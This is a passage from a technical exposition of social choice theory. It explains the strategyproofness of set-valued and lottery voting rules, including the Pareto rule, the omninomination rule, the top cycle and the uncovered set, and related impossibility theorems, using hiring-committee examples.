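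A lottery rule is ordinally efficient if it never returns a lottery that another one improves on in this way. This is weaker than the ex ante efficiency that Gibbard considered, because the improvement must hold for all fitting utility functions at once. With strict rankings, a random dictatorship with equal weights is ordinally efficient and strongly strategyproof as well as anonymous and neutral. With ties, even weak strategyproofness is too much to ask:

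*If there are at least four voters and four alternatives, and rankings may contain ties, no anonymous and neutral lottery rule is both ordinally efficient and weakly strategyproof.*

With fewer than four alternatives, random serial dictatorship meets all the conditions. Brandl and colleagues found their proof with a solver that handles inequalities between probabilities as well as logical formulas. The proof involves 47 profiles, and a separate program, Isabelle/HOL, checked it. Brandt and Lederer later found a proof that involves only 13 profiles and fills less than two pages. When Brandl and colleagues published the theorem, nobody knew whether it needed neutrality.

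Ordinal efficiency is a demanding condition for lotteries, and the theorem does not cover rules that satisfy only ex post efficiency. Brandt and Lederer leave open whether every lottery rule that is ex post efficient and weakly strategyproof on rankings with ties gives positive probability only to alternatives that at least one voter ranks at the top.

For strict rankings, the answer is no. With three or four voters, a rule can choose the alternative that beats every other in pairwise majority votes, if there is one, and otherwise draw lots among all the voters' favourites. This rule is efficient and weakly strategyproof. On the hiring committee's original profile, all three members rank *d* second, but the rule chooses *d* with certainty because *d* beats each of the other four candidates. If the answer for rankings with ties is yes, a committee that also accepts ballots with ties cannot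 give *d* any chance at this profile, even though none of its ballots contains a tie.

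## Rules that survive and the size of their choice sets

An efficient rule can avoid putting one or two voters in control if the designer requires strict rankings and asks only for weak even-chance strategyproofness. The designer can also allow ties on ballots and ask only for Kelly-strategyproofness, which suits voters who know nothing about how the winner will be picked from the chosen set. Fair and efficient rules exist in both cases, but they tend to return large choice sets.

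### The Pareto rule when voters report ties

When rankings can contain ties, a voter can manipulate the Pareto rule in Fishburn's sense but not in Kelly's. Feldman derived the Kelly result from the fact that neither optimists nor pessimists can manipulate the rule, and his argument also covers rankings with ties.

An optimist cannot gain by lying because the Pareto rule always returns one of his favourites when he is honest. A pessimist cannot gain either. Let *w* be the worst alternative in the set he gets by being honest, and suppose that a lie gives him a set in which everything is better than *w*. The new set excludes *w*, so some alternative dominates *w* when he lies. Dominance is transitive, so some undominated alternative *x* dominates *w*, and *x* belongs to the new set. The other voters have not changed their ballots, so they all rank *x* at least as high as *w*, and the liar truly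 prefers *x* to *w*. Therefore *x* also dominates *w* when he is honest, and the rule could not have returned *w*.

Now suppose that a voter gains in Kelly's sense by lying, so everything in the new set is at least as good as everything in the old one. The old set contains one of the voter's favourites, so the new set contains only favourites. For the gain to be strict, the old set must also contain something worse. A pessimist would then gain from the same lie, which is impossible.

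This protection depends on the voter's ignorance. The previous section opened with a lie that helps under a fair draw. Brandt, Saile and Stricker use an example of Feldman's to show that lying can also help if a chair breaks the tie. Voter 1 ranks *a* first with *b* and *c* tied below it, and voter 2 ranks *b* and *c* tied above *a*. The rule returns all three, but if voter 1 reports *a*, *b*, *c*, it returns {*a*, *b*}, because *b* now dominates *c*. A chair who ranks *c*, *a*, *b* would then select *a* instead of *c*. If the chair has any other strict ranking, voter 1 is equally happy with both selections.

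A smaller efficient rule, which returns only the undominated alternatives that are some voter's favourite, has the same protection. If *x* dominates a voter's favourite, *x* must be a favourite of that voter too, so the proof above still works. On the hiring committee's original profile, this rule returns {*a*, *b*, *c*}, while the Pareto rule also returns *d*.

### Rules that use only favourites

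With strict rankings, the omninomination rule meets a stronger condition, weak even-chance strategyproofness. Brandt and Lederer prove this with a simple test for all lottery rules that depend only on the voters' favourites:

*With strict rankings, such a rule is weakly strategyproof if and only if every misreport that changes the lottery lowers the probability of the liar's true favourite.*

If that probability falls, a voter who cares almost only about his favourite loses, so the lie does not help for some utility functions. For the converse, suppose that a voter whose favourite is *x* can change the lottery without lowering the probability of *x*. The rule does not depend on how he ranks the other alternatives, so he could rank them in any order. If he ranks those whose probability falls at the bottom, the lie moves probability up his ranking, and he gains for every utility function consistent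 with that ranking.

The omninomination rule passes this test because, as an earlier section showed, every lie that changes the result makes the liar's favourite less likely to win.

Plurality is not strategyproof. Suppose that three of seven voters rank *a* first, two rank *b* first and two rank *c* first, so plurality returns {*a*}. A voter who ranks *c*, *b*, *a* can report *b* as his favourite and produce a tie between *a* and *b*, which he prefers to *a* winning alone. He loses nothing by doing so, since *c* would not have won anyway.

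### Two thresholds

Brandt and Lederer also determine which rules remain if the rule must be anonymous and neutral and give equal chances to everything it returns. Each of these rules has two thresholds. The first is a quota *q*, which must be more than half the number of voters *n* and can be as high as *n* + 1. The second is a ceiling *r* on the number of different favourites, which can be anything from 0 to one less than the number of alternatives. The rule works as follows:

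1. If at least *q* voters rank the same alternative first, return it alone.
2. Otherwise, if the voters have at most *r* different favourites, return all of these favourites.
3. Otherwise, return every alternative.

*With strict rankings, an anonymous and neutral even-chance rule that uses only favourites is weakly strategyproof if and only if it has this form.*

The quota lets a large enough majority override everyone else. It has to exceed half the electorate, because otherwise two alternatives could reach it at once. A quota of *n* + 1 can never be met, so it disables the override. The ceiling makes the rule return every alternative when opinions are too scattered.

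Neither threshold lets a voter tell a lie that helps him under every utility function. If he pushes another alternative over the quota, his own favourite has no chance. If he pushes the number of favourites over the ceiling, his own favourite shares the draw with more alternatives. He can bring the number under the ceiling only by abandoning a favourite that nobody else named.

The proof that no other rules qualify first shows that a rule returning one alternative must also return every alternative with more first places. Suppose instead that *x* has more first places than *y*, but the rule returns *y* without *x*. Let supporters of *x* switch to *y* one at a time. Since *x* has no probability to lose, the test above implies that the set never changes. After enough switches, *x* and *y* have traded their numbers of first places, so equal treatment requires a set with *x* and without *y*,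 which contradicts the set being unchanged.

Let *q* be the smallest number of first places with which any alternative wins alone. The other voters' favourites are not chosen at that profile, so these voters cannot change the result by ranking something else first. The alternative therefore wins alone whenever it has at least *q* first places. When no alternative has *q* first places, Brandt and Lederer show that the set must contain every favourite. If the set also contains an alternative that nobody ranks first, it must contain all the others, since they are at least as popular. The number of different favourites determines whether the set contains only the favourites or all alternatives.

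An ex post efficient rule that uses only voters' favourites cannot return an alternative that nobody ranks first. Suppose *e* is such an alternative. If all voters rank *e* last, other alternatives dominate it, so the rule must exclude it. The rule returns the same set wherever voters place *e* below the top, so it must exclude *e* in those cases too. This leaves only the omninomination rule, possibly with an override for an alternative that reaches the quota.

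### Seven voters

If the hiring committee grows to seven members and still has five candidates, there are four efficient rules of this kind, with quotas from 4 to 7. A quota of 7 gives the plain omninomination rule, because a candidate whom everyone ranks first is the only favourite anyway.

| First places | Quota 4 | Quota 5 | Quota 6 | Quota 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* 3, *b* 2, *c* 2 | {*a*, *b*, *c*} | {*a*, *b*, *c*} | {*a*, *b*, *c*} | {*a*, *b*, *c*} |
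| *a* 4, *b* 2, *c* 1 | {*a*} | {*a*, *b*, *c*} | {*a*, *b*, *c*} | {*a*, *b*, *c*} |
| *a* 5, *b* 1, *c* 1 | {*a*} | {*a*} | {*a*, *b*, *c*} | {*a*, *b*, *c*} |
| *a* 6, *b* 1 | {*a*} | {*a*} | {*a*} | {*a*, *b*} |

With a ceiling of 2, the first row would contain too many favourites, and the rule would return all five candidates even if everyone ranked *e* last.

Brandt and Lederer note that the lowest possible quota, a bare majority, leaves the least to chance. It also removes the lone dissenter's power. Every voter is a nominator if the quota is 7, but nobody is if it is lower, because six members can then exclude the seventh's favourite.

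Taylor's version of the Duggan-Schwartz theorem implies that an efficient rule without a nominator must be open to manipulation by an optimist or a pessimist. In the second row, take a quota of 5 and suppose the member who ranks *c* first ranks *a* second. If he reports *a* as his favourite, *a* reaches the quota and wins alone. A pessimist would do this to remove *b* from the choice set. The lie does not violate the weak condition, because a member who cares almost only about *c* would be worse off telling it.

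When rankings are strict, requiring only Kelly-strategyproofness allows more rules that use only voters' favourites. Brandt and colleagues describe one that returns the two alternatives with the most first places, along with any that tie for second place. If all voters have the same favourite, it returns only that one. The rule is efficient, and with at least five voters and three alternatives it has no nominator.

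However, a voter who knows a little about the tie-break can manipulate the rule. Suppose that *a* has three first places, *b* has two, and *c* and *d* have one each. The rule returns {*a*, *b*}. If the voter who ranks *c*, *d*, *a*, *b* reports *d* as his favourite, *d* ties with *b* and the rule returns {*a*, *b*, *d*}. The voter prefers *d* to both *a* and *b*, so adding it is a gain in Fishburn's sense, though not in Kelly's.

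### Why every voter becomes a nominator

Ties on the ballot make it much harder for a Kelly-strategyproof rule to return small sets. Brandt and colleagues prove this for several broad classes of rules. One class is the support-based rules, whose result depends only on how many voters strictly prefer *x* to *y* for each pair of alternatives. The Pareto rule is support-based because *x* dominates *y* exactly when someone prefers *x* to *y* and nobody prefers *y* to *x*.

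*If there are at least three alternatives and rankings may contain ties, every voter is a nominator under every support-based rule that is ex post efficient and Kelly-strategyproof.*

The proof is short for three voters and three alternatives. If some voter is not a nominator, then no voter is a nominator, because support-based rules are anonymous. Any two voters who rank the same alternative alone at the top then make it the only winner, by the previous section's result on non-nominators.

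| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Chosen set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a*, *c*, *b* | *c*, *b*, *a* | *a*, *b*, *c* | {*a*} |
| 2 | *a*, *c*, *b* | *c*, *b*, *a* | *a* and *b* level, then *c* | within {*a*, *b*} |
| 3 | *a*, *c*, *b* | *c*, then *a* and *b* level | *b*, *a*, *c* | within {*a*, *b*} |
| 4 | *a*, *c*, *b* | *c*, *b*, *a* | *b*, *a*, *c* | {*b*} |

At profile 1, voters 1 and 3 both rank *a* first. When voter 3 raises *b* to tie with *a*, the top condition keeps the chosen set within his two favourites. From profile 2 to profile 3, voters 2 and 3 swap their preferences between *a* and *b*. This changes none of the pairwise counts, so the rule returns the same set.

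Voter 2 then breaks the tie at the bottom of his ranking, and the bottom condition keeps the set within {*a*, *b*}. But at profile 4 he could get {*b*} by ranking *b* first, because voter 3 ranks it first too. He prefers *b* to *a*, so the set must already be {*b*}.

Renaming *a* as *c*, *c* as *b*, and *b* as *a* leaves profile 4 with the same three rankings, held by different voters. The same argument with the new names shows that the rule returns {*a*} at this profile, which is a contradiction. For larger electorates, Brandt and colleagues use exchanges of this kind to show that smaller and smaller groups are decisive, until two separate groups could each force a different winner.

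The result does not extend to all anonymous rules. Brandt and colleagues construct an efficient, anonymous and Kelly-strategyproof rule that slightly extends Pareto dominance. Under this rule, *x* also dominates *y* if all voters but one have *x* among their favourites, at least two voters prefer *x* to *y*, and at most one prefers *y* to *x*. A lone dissenter can then no longer keep his favourite in the set. However, under every efficient, anonymous and Kelly-strategyproof rule, if more than half the voters submit the same ranking, the set contains at least one of their favourites. Nobody knows how far below one half this threshold can be lowered and still hold for all such rules.

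### Ranks are not enough

A rule is rank-based if its result depends only on which ranks each alternative receives, not on which voters give them. When ballots contain ties, the rank of *x* on a ballot consists of the number of alternatives the voter places above *x* and the number he places level with it. Plurality, all other scoring rules and the omninomination rule are rank-based.

*If rankings may contain ties, no rank-based rule is both ex post efficient and Kelly-strategyproof when there are at least four alternatives and three voters, or at least five alternatives and two voters.*

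An argument like the one for support-based rules shows that every voter would have to be a nominator. But efficiency alone prevents this. Take three voters and four alternatives:

| Profile | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Dominated by *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a*, *b* above *c*, *d* | *c*, *d* above *a*, *b* | *a* above the rest | *b* |
| 2 | *a*, *c* above *b*, *d* | *b*, *d* above *a*, *c* | *a* above the rest | *c* |
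| 3 | *a*, *d* above *b*, *c* | *b*, *c* above *a*, *d* | *a* above the rest | *d* |

Alternatives on the same side of "above" are tied. Each alternative receives the same ranks in all three profiles, so a rank-based rule returns the same set for all three. Efficiency excludes *b* at the first profile, *c* at the second and *d* at the third, so the set must be {*a*}. Voter 2 ranks *a* at the bottom, so he is not a nominator.

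The bounds are exact. With at most three alternatives, or with four alternatives and two voters, the ranks are enough to identify every dominated alternative, so the Pareto rule is rank-based and satisfies all the conditions. If all rankings are strict, the omninomination rule satisfies them for any number of voters and alternatives.

### An alternative that loses every comparison

The third theorem of Brandt and colleagues concerns Condorcet losers, which are alternatives that would lose a head-to-head vote against every other alternative.

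*If rankings may contain ties, and there are at least three alternatives and four voters, every non-imposing and Kelly-strategyproof rule returns the Condorcet loser at some profile.*

This theorem covers every efficient and Kelly-strategyproof rule, because efficient rules are non-imposing. It does not require anonymity or neutrality. Suppose one of seven voters ranks *e* first and the other six rank it last. The Pareto rule returns *e* along with other alternatives, and a rule that makes the lone supporter a dictator returns only *e*.

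The proof first shows that any majority can veto an alternative under a rule that never returns Condorcet losers. If a majority ranks *x* alone at the bottom, *x* is the Condorcet loser, so the rule excludes it. Brandt and colleagues prove that, under a non-imposing and Kelly-strategyproof rule, every group that can veto alternatives in this way is also decisive. Every majority would therefore be decisive, but they construct profiles at which overlapping majorities would then force different winners.

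A designer can avoid Condorcet losers by giving up non-imposition. The rule that returns every alternative except the Condorcet loser is Kelly-strategyproof. But when there are three or more alternatives, it always returns at least two of them, even if all voters agree on the best one.

These theorems also apply to lottery rules, with the set of alternatives that have positive probability in place of the chosen set. An efficient support-based lottery rule that satisfies the corresponding strategyproofness condition must give every voter some chance of getting a favourite. This is less troubling for a lottery because the lone supporter's favourite can have a very small chance, whereas on a shortlist it has the same standing as the other six voters' favourite.

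### How large the sets become

Brandt and colleagues conclude that only rather indecisive rules can be Kelly-strategyproof when voters may report ties. Strict rankings do not guarantee small sets either. The table shows the average number of alternatives returned when there are five alternatives and each voter's strict ranking is drawn independently and uniformly at random.

| Rule | 3 voters | 7 voters | 25 voters |
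|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto rule | 3.34 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Omninomination rule | 2.44 | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Omninomination rule with a majority quota | 1.96 | 3.58 | 4.97 |

A majority quota will help more with real voters than with random ones, because real voters agree more often. In a national election without a quota, however, the omninomination rule would return every candidate who votes for himself.

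When the set is this large, the later tie-break mostly determines the winner. If a hiring committee shortlists all five candidates and the chair picks his favorite, he has as much power as a dictator. The voters had no reason to lie, but their honest votes had little effect on the result.

The tie-break can also give voters a reason to lie. Suppose the committee uses the omninomination rule, appoints the shortlisted candidate with the most first places and breaks any remaining tie alphabetically. The whole procedure is then plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking, which voter 2 could manipulate on the committee's original profile.

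Salvador Barberà observed that most theorems on set-valued rules resemble the classic theorem for single winners. According to *Manipulation of social choice correspondences* (2025), this suggests that allowing ties still leaves no significant room for strategyproofness. That seems right for elections that must produce one winner from the ballots alone, if "room" means how much of the final decision a strategyproof rule can make.

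### Is it enough to exclude bad options?

Another defense of large choice sets is that a voting rule should only exclude bad options and leave the choice among the rest to a later stage that can use other information, such as interviews. Excluding dominated candidates is uncontroversial, because nobody on the committee would object to replacing a dominated candidate with one who dominates it.

Honest ballots are also useful at that later stage, because a chair who knows the members' true rankings can look for a good compromise among the shortlisted candidates. But if members can predict how the chair will use their ballots, they again have a reason to misreport their rankings.

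*Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains* (2026) distinguishes between sets that a later decision will narrow down and sets that are themselves the final choice. If the committee hires everyone it selects, a large set means many hires and need not reflect indecision, but the strategyproofness conditions used here would no longer be appropriate.

For a committee with one post, the defence depends on what counts as a bad option. Efficient rules exclude a candidate if everyone prefers the same replacement, but most people would also call a candidate bad if six of seven members rank him last. The Pareto and omninomination rules keep him on the shortlist if the seventh member ranks him first. A majority quota excludes him only if at least four of the other six have the same favourite. If three favour *a* and three favour *b*, he stays on the shortlist and has a one-in-three chance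 of winning a fair draw.

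## Efficiency against majority choice

A rule based on head-to-head votes can exclude a candidate whom six of seven members rank last, even if the seventh ranks him first. But majority preferences can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A rule that handles cycles without rewarding members for misreporting their preferences may select a candidate even when every member prefers the same rival.

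### A circle of majorities

Take a committee of five with five candidates.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | *b* | *e* | *d* | *c* | *a* |
| Voter 2 | *a* | *b* | *c* | *e* | *d* |
| Voter 3 | *e* | *d* | *c* | *a* | *b* |
| Voter 4 | *b* | *c* | *a* | *e* | *d* |
| Voter 5 | *e* | *d* | *a* | *b* | *c* |

One candidate beats another if more voters prefer the first to the second. Here *a* beats *b*; *b* beats *c*, *d* and *e*; *c* beats *a*; *d* beats *a* and *c*; and *e* beats *a*, *c* and *d*. These victories form the majority relation. All five voters prefer *e* to *d*, four prefer *b* to *c*, and every other majority is three to two.

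A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other alternative. This profile has none, because *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *e* and *e* beats *a*. A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it returns only the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Two well-known Condorcet-consistent rules differ in what they return when there is no Condorcet winner.

The top cycle is the smallest non-empty set whose members all beat everything outside it. An alternative belongs to it if a chain of victories leads from it to every other alternative (a tie counts as a link in both directions). Here the top cycle contains all five alternatives. Even *d* is in it, because *d* beats *a*, *a* beats *b*, and *b* beats *c* and *e*. So the top cycle is not efficient.

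The uncovered set is more selective. An alternative *x* covers *y* if *x* beats *y* and everything that *y* beats. Here *e* covers *d*, since both beat *a* and *c*, and *e* also covers *c*. Nothing covers *a*, *b* or *e*, so the uncovered set is {*a*, *b*, *e*}.

With strict rankings, the uncovered set is always efficient. If everyone prefers *x* to *y*, then *x* beats *y*. Whenever *y* beats *z*, the majority that prefers *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*, so *x* beats *z* too. So *x* covers *y*, and *y* is not in the uncovered set.

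The uncovered set also excludes *c*, although no candidate dominates *c*. Any efficient majority-based rule, meaning one whose result depends only on the majority relation, must do the same. Brandt and Geist (2016) show in *Finding Strategyproof Social Choice Functions via SAT Solving* that whenever *x* covers *y*, there is a profile with the same majority relation in which every voter prefers *x* to *y*. A majority-based rule gives the same result for both profiles, so to be efficient it must exclude *y* from both. A majority-based rule is therefore efficient exactly when it always chooses only candidates in the uncovered set.

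### Moving losers down

If ballots may contain ties, voters can manipulate every Condorcet-consistent rule, even in Kelly's sense. For strict rankings, *Set-Monotonicity Implies Kelly-Strategyproofness* shows that a rule is Kelly-strategyproof if it is set-monotonic, meaning that the chosen set stays the same whenever a voter moves an unchosen alternative down his ranking.

To see why this prevents manipulation, suppose a voter gets the set *Y* by voting honestly and *X* by lying, and he prefers *X* in Kelly's sense. Let *w* be the member of *X* that he truly likes least. Then everything in *Y*, except perhaps *w*, is worse than *w*. A third ranking puts *w* and everything he truly prefers to it at the top, in the order he gave when lying, followed by everything worse than *w* in his true order.

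1. He can get from his honest ranking to the third one by rearranging the upper part. The only possible member of *Y* there is *w*, which starts at the bottom of that part and can only rise. Only alternatives outside *Y* move down, so the set remains *Y*.
2. He can get from the lie to the third ranking by moving down the alternatives that are worse than *w* and reordering them. None of them is in *X*, so the set remains *X*.

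The same ranking would have to produce both *X* and *Y*, which is impossible.

The top cycle, the Pareto rule and the omninomination rule are all set-monotonic. The uncovered set is not, but it has a set-monotonic refinement, Bhaskar Dutta's minimal covering set. This is the smallest set of alternatives such that, for each alternative outside it, some member covers that alternative when all other outsiders are removed.

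Kelly-strategyproofness carries over from the smaller rule to the larger one. If every member of *X* is at least as good as every member of *Y*, the same holds for any subsets of *X* and *Y*. A gain under the larger rule would therefore also be a gain under the smaller one, unless the smaller rule returned a single alternative where the larger one did not. That cannot happen here, because both rules return a single alternative only when it is the Condorcet winner.

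So for strict rankings, majority choice, efficiency and Kelly-strategyproofness are compatible. But the uncovered set is often large, and with many alternatives and random majorities, it almost always contains all of them. The bipartisan set is smaller, containing half of all alternatives on average. It consists of the alternatives that players name with positive probability in the equilibrium of a game where two players each name an alternative and the one whose alternative beats the other's wins. Brandt and Geist used a computer to find even smaller Kelly-strategyproof rules. With six alternatives, the best one returns 45% of them on average.

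### The uncovered set under Fishburn's comparison

Under Fishburn's comparison, a voter also gains when a lie removes only the worst members of the set. The uncovered set allows such lies, as one of Brandt and Geist's profiles shows.

| | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Voter 1 | *b*, *e*, *c*, *d*, *a* |
| Voter 2 | *c*, *d*, *a*, *e*, *b* |
| Voter 3 | *c*, *e*, *d*, *b*, *a* |
| Voter 4 | *a*, *e*, *d*, *b*, *c* |
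| Voter 5 | *b*, *a*, *e*, *c*, *d* |

Here *b* beats *c*, *c* beats *d* and *d* beats *b*. All three beat *a* and lose to *e*, while *a* beats *e*. No alternative covers another, so the uncovered set contains all five.

If voter 1 instead reports *b*, *c*, *a*, *e*, *d*, the only changes are that *a* now beats *d* and *c* now beats *e*. As a result, *c* covers *a*, *e* covers *d*, and the uncovered set shrinks to {*b*, *c*, *e*}, losing the two alternatives voter 1 likes least. The old and new sets are not comparable in Kelly's sense because they share three members.

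The top cycle contains all five alternatives before and after the lie. No voter can manipulate the top cycle in Fishburn's sense. Suppose an honest vote gives *Y* and a lie gives a set *X* that the voter prefers.

- If *X* is part of *Y*, he ranks everything in *X* above everything he removed. After the lie, *X* beats the removed alternatives. His honest ranking supports *X* against them at least as strongly, so *X* beats them at the honest profile too. *X* also beats everything outside *Y* there, so the top cycle would have been no larger than *X*.
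- If *X* has members outside *Y*, he ranks these newcomers above everything in *Y*. At the honest profile *Y* beats them, and a lie can only weaken them against *Y*, so *Y* still beats them. No member of *Y* can then have left the set, because the newcomers would have to beat it. So *Y* is part of *X* and still beats everything else, and the top cycle after the lie would be no larger than *Y*.

### The price of using only margins

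The top cycle is the only rule of its kind that passes this test. The majority margin of *x* over *y* is the number of voters who prefer *x* minus the number who prefer *y*. A rule is pairwise if its result depends only on these margins, which includes every majority-based rule. It is homogeneous if replacing each voter with the same number of copies leaves the result unchanged. It satisfies set non-imposition if, for every non-empty set, there is a profile at which it returns exactly that set. For rules that accept strict rankings from electorates of any size, *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* proves:

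*The top cycle is the only pairwise rule that is Fishburn-strategyproof and homogeneous and satisfies set non-imposition.*

Replacing set non-imposition with neutrality and ordinary non-imposition allows a few more rules, such as the Condorcet rule. But each returns a set whose members beat everything outside it, and every such set contains the top cycle. On this section's first profile, these rules must therefore all return *d*, which *e* dominates, so none of them is efficient.

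The reason is that margins do not always reveal unanimity. A margin of five means unanimity among five voters but a six-to-one split among seven. If the number of voters is fixed, the margins identify every dominated alternative. The Pareto rule is then pairwise and meets all the theorem's conditions.

*Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness* calls the inefficiency tolerable because unanimous preferences are rare in large electorates and most real elections have a Condorcet winner. The first reason has little force for a small electorate, such as a hiring committee of five.

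A committee that can look at the full rankings can do better by first removing all dominated candidates and then computing the top cycle of the rest. On the first profile this gives {*a*, *b*, *c*, *e*}. The procedure is efficient, Condorcet-consistent and Fishburn-strategyproof, but reversing the two steps makes it open to manipulation.

### A search by computer

Before this characterization, Brandt and Geist had found that efficiency and Fishburn-strategyproofness conflict for majority-based rules. They used a satisfiability solver, a program that determines whether some assignment of values makes a logical formula true.

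With five alternatives and an odd number of voters there are 1,024 possible majority relations and 31 non-empty sets, which leave about 10¹⁸ neutral majority-based rules. That is too many to check one by one. Instead, the formula has a variable for each combination of a majority relation *T* and a set *X*, which is true if the rule returns *X* at *T*. The axioms become conditions on these variables:

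- *A rule.* For each *T*, exactly one of the variables is true.
- *Neutrality.* Relations that differ only in the names of the alternatives have correspondingly renamed sets. This reduces the 1,024 relations to 12 different cases.
- *Efficiency.* The set at *T* lies within the uncovered set.
- *Strategyproofness.* If a voter could turn *T* into *T*′ and would prefer *X*′ to *X*, the rule must not return *X* at *T* and *X*′ at *T*′.

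The last condition does not involve the other voters. A voter can turn *T* into *T*′ at some profile exactly when his true ranking agrees with *T* on every pair whose result changes. When it does, one can choose the other ballots so that those pairs are tied without his ballot and every other pair has a margin of two. His ballot then determines the results of only the pairs that change.

For five alternatives, the solver found within seconds that no assignment satisfies the formula. This impossibility extends to larger numbers of alternatives. If a suitable rule existed for six, restricting it to majority relations in which the sixth alternative loses to all the others would give a suitable rule for five, since efficiency would keep the sixth out of the chosen set, but no such rule exists. The same argument then rules out a suitable rule for seven alternatives, and so on.

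*If there are at least five alternatives, no majority-based rule is both efficient and Fishburn-strategyproof.*

The bound on alternatives is exact, because the uncovered set satisfies both conditions when there are at most four alternatives and an odd number of voters. The proof needs seven voters, and Brandt and Geist leave open whether fewer would be enough.

They also turned the computer's answer into a proof that people can check. From more than three million conditions, they extracted 16 that cannot all hold. These conditions show that the rule must agree with the uncovered set at the two majority relations in voter 1's manipulation above. At the honest relation, for instance, the rule cannot return {*e*}. If it did, a voter who ranks *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*, *e* could make *a* the Condorcet winner by moving it to the top, and he prefers *a* to *e*. Similar lies exclude every other set except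 the full one. At the other relation the rule must return {*b*, *c*, *e*}, so voter 1's lie works against every efficient majority-based rule.

Others have since used the method on related questions. Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*, used the proof assistant Lean to verify that their formula correctly expresses the axioms. Eberl and Lederer, in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, applied a solver to methods that combine the voters' rankings into a single ranking. No such method is anonymous, unanimous and strategyproof when there are four or more alternatives.

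### When the committee draws lots

The repaired top cycle, which removes dominated candidates first, is strategyproof under Fishburn's comparison but not under equal chances. On this section's first profile it returns {*a*, *b*, *c*, *e*}. If voter 3, who ranks *e*, *d*, *c*, *a*, *b*, reports *d*, *a*, *e*, *b*, *c* instead, *e* no longer dominates *d*, but *b* now dominates *c*. The rule then returns {*a*, *b*, *d*, *e*}, which replaces *c* with *d*, a candidate voter 3 prefers.

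If a fair draw picks the winner, voter 3 gains under every utility function consistent with his ranking, because *d* has replaced *c*. But Fishburn's comparison does not rank the two sets, because a chair might pick *e* from the first and *d* from the second.

Brandt and Lederer prove that every Condorcet-consistent and efficient rule has this kind of problem:

*If there are at least five alternatives and an odd number of at least five voters, no even-chance rule is weakly strategyproof, Condorcet-consistent and ex post efficient, even for strict rankings.*

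The proof shows that any such rule would have to return the same two sets at these two profiles. Two preliminary steps rule out small sets.

If the rule returns a single alternative *x*, then *x* is the Condorcet winner. Suppose instead that some *y* beats *x*. Choose a bare majority who prefer *y* to *x*, and let the other voters switch, one at a time, to ranking *x* first and *y* second. The result stays {*x*}, because a voter whose switch changed it could gain by switching back. If one member of the majority now ranks *y* first, *y* beats every other alternative and the rule returns {*y*}. That voter prefers *y* to *x* and so gains, which contradicts strategyproofness.

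The rule never returns exactly two alternatives. Suppose it returned {*x*, *y*} and *x* beats *y*. Let each voter in turn lift both to the top of his ranking without changing their order. By weak strategyproofness, the set stays the same at each step. But at the end *x* is the Condorcet winner, so the rule must return {*x*}.

Neither profile has a Condorcet winner, so the rule returns at least three candidates at each. Efficiency excludes *d* at the honest profile and *c* after voter 3 lies. That leaves four candidates, and we still have to show that the rule cannot omit any of them.

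| Profile | Suppose the set is | Changes that preserve it | Change that creates a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | {*b*, *c*, *e*} | none | Voter 2 swaps *a* and *b*: {*b*} |
| Honest | {*a*, *c*, *e*} | none | Voter 1 swaps *b* and *e*: {*e*} |
| Honest | {*a*, *b*, *c*} | Voters 4 and 2 swap *b* and *c* | Voter 3 puts *c* first: {*c*} |
| Honest | {*a*, *b*, *e*} | Voter 5 puts *a* first | Voter 1 swaps *c* and *a*: {*a*} |
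| After the lie | {*b*, *d*, *e*} | none | Voter 2 swaps *a* and *b*: {*b*} |
| After the lie | {*a*, *b*, *e*} | none | Voter 3 swaps *d* and *a*: {*a*} |
| After the lie | {*a*, *b*, *d*} | Voter 4 puts *d* first | Voter 5 swaps *e* and *d*: {*d*} |
| After the lie | {*a*, *d*, *e*} | Voter 3 swaps *a* and *e* | Voter 1 swaps *b* and *e*: {*e*} |

The changes in the third column preserve the set because the voter's new ranking puts the missing candidate last of the four. If that candidate entered the set, the voter would gain by switching back. The voter in the last column gains by making the change in every row except the fourth, where he gains by reversing it because he prefers *b* and *e* to *a*.

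The rule must therefore return {*a*, *b*, *c*, *e*} when voter 3 is honest and {*a*, *b*, *d*, *e*} when he lies, so he can manipulate it. For larger odd numbers of voters, Brandt and Lederer add equal numbers of voters with voter 4's ranking and voter 5's ranking. They place any further alternatives at the bottom of every ranking.

### Where the bounds lie

The theorem does not extend to three or four voters, because the committee can then elect the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise draw lots among all the voters' favourites. With five voters, this rule can be manipulated. If voter 5 in the first profile instead ranks *a*, *e*, *d*, *b*, *c* and voter 1 ranks *b*, *e*, *d*, *a*, *c*, then *a* is the Condorcet winner. But if voter 1 reports *c* above *a*, then *c* beats *a*, and the rule returns the favourites {*a*, *b*, *e*}. Voter 1 prefers both *b* and *e* to *a*, so this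 is a gain even in Kelly's sense.

With at most four alternatives, a different rule works for any number of voters. It elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. If two alternatives are each the favourite of exactly half the voters, it returns those two. Otherwise, it follows the Pareto rule.

Any two of the theorem's three conditions are compatible. The Condorcet rule violates only efficiency, the omninomination rule only Condorcet-consistency, and the uncovered set only weak strategyproofness. When the number of voters is even and at least eight, Brandt and Lederer prove the impossibility only under a stronger condition, that the rule return an alternative alone if and only if it is the Condorcet winner.

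### Lotteries with unequal chances

Brandt and Lederer conjecture that the theorem does not need equal chances, so that no weakly strategyproof lottery rule at all is both efficient and Condorcet-consistent. They prove a related result for pairwise rules, which does not assume Condorcet-consistency:

*If there are at least five alternatives, no pairwise and neutral lottery rule for electorates of any size is both weakly strategyproof and ex post efficient.*

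This proof also ends with two profiles. In the first, voter 1 ranks *a*, *b*, *e*, *c*, *d*, voter 2 ranks *b*, *c*, *e*, *a*, *d*, and voter 3 ranks *e*, *c*, *a*, *b*, *d*. The axioms force the rule to give *a*, *b* and *e* a chance of 1/3 each. If voter 2 swaps *e* and *a*, the rule must give 1/3 each to *a*, *b* and *c*. Voter 2 prefers *c* to *e*, so he gains.

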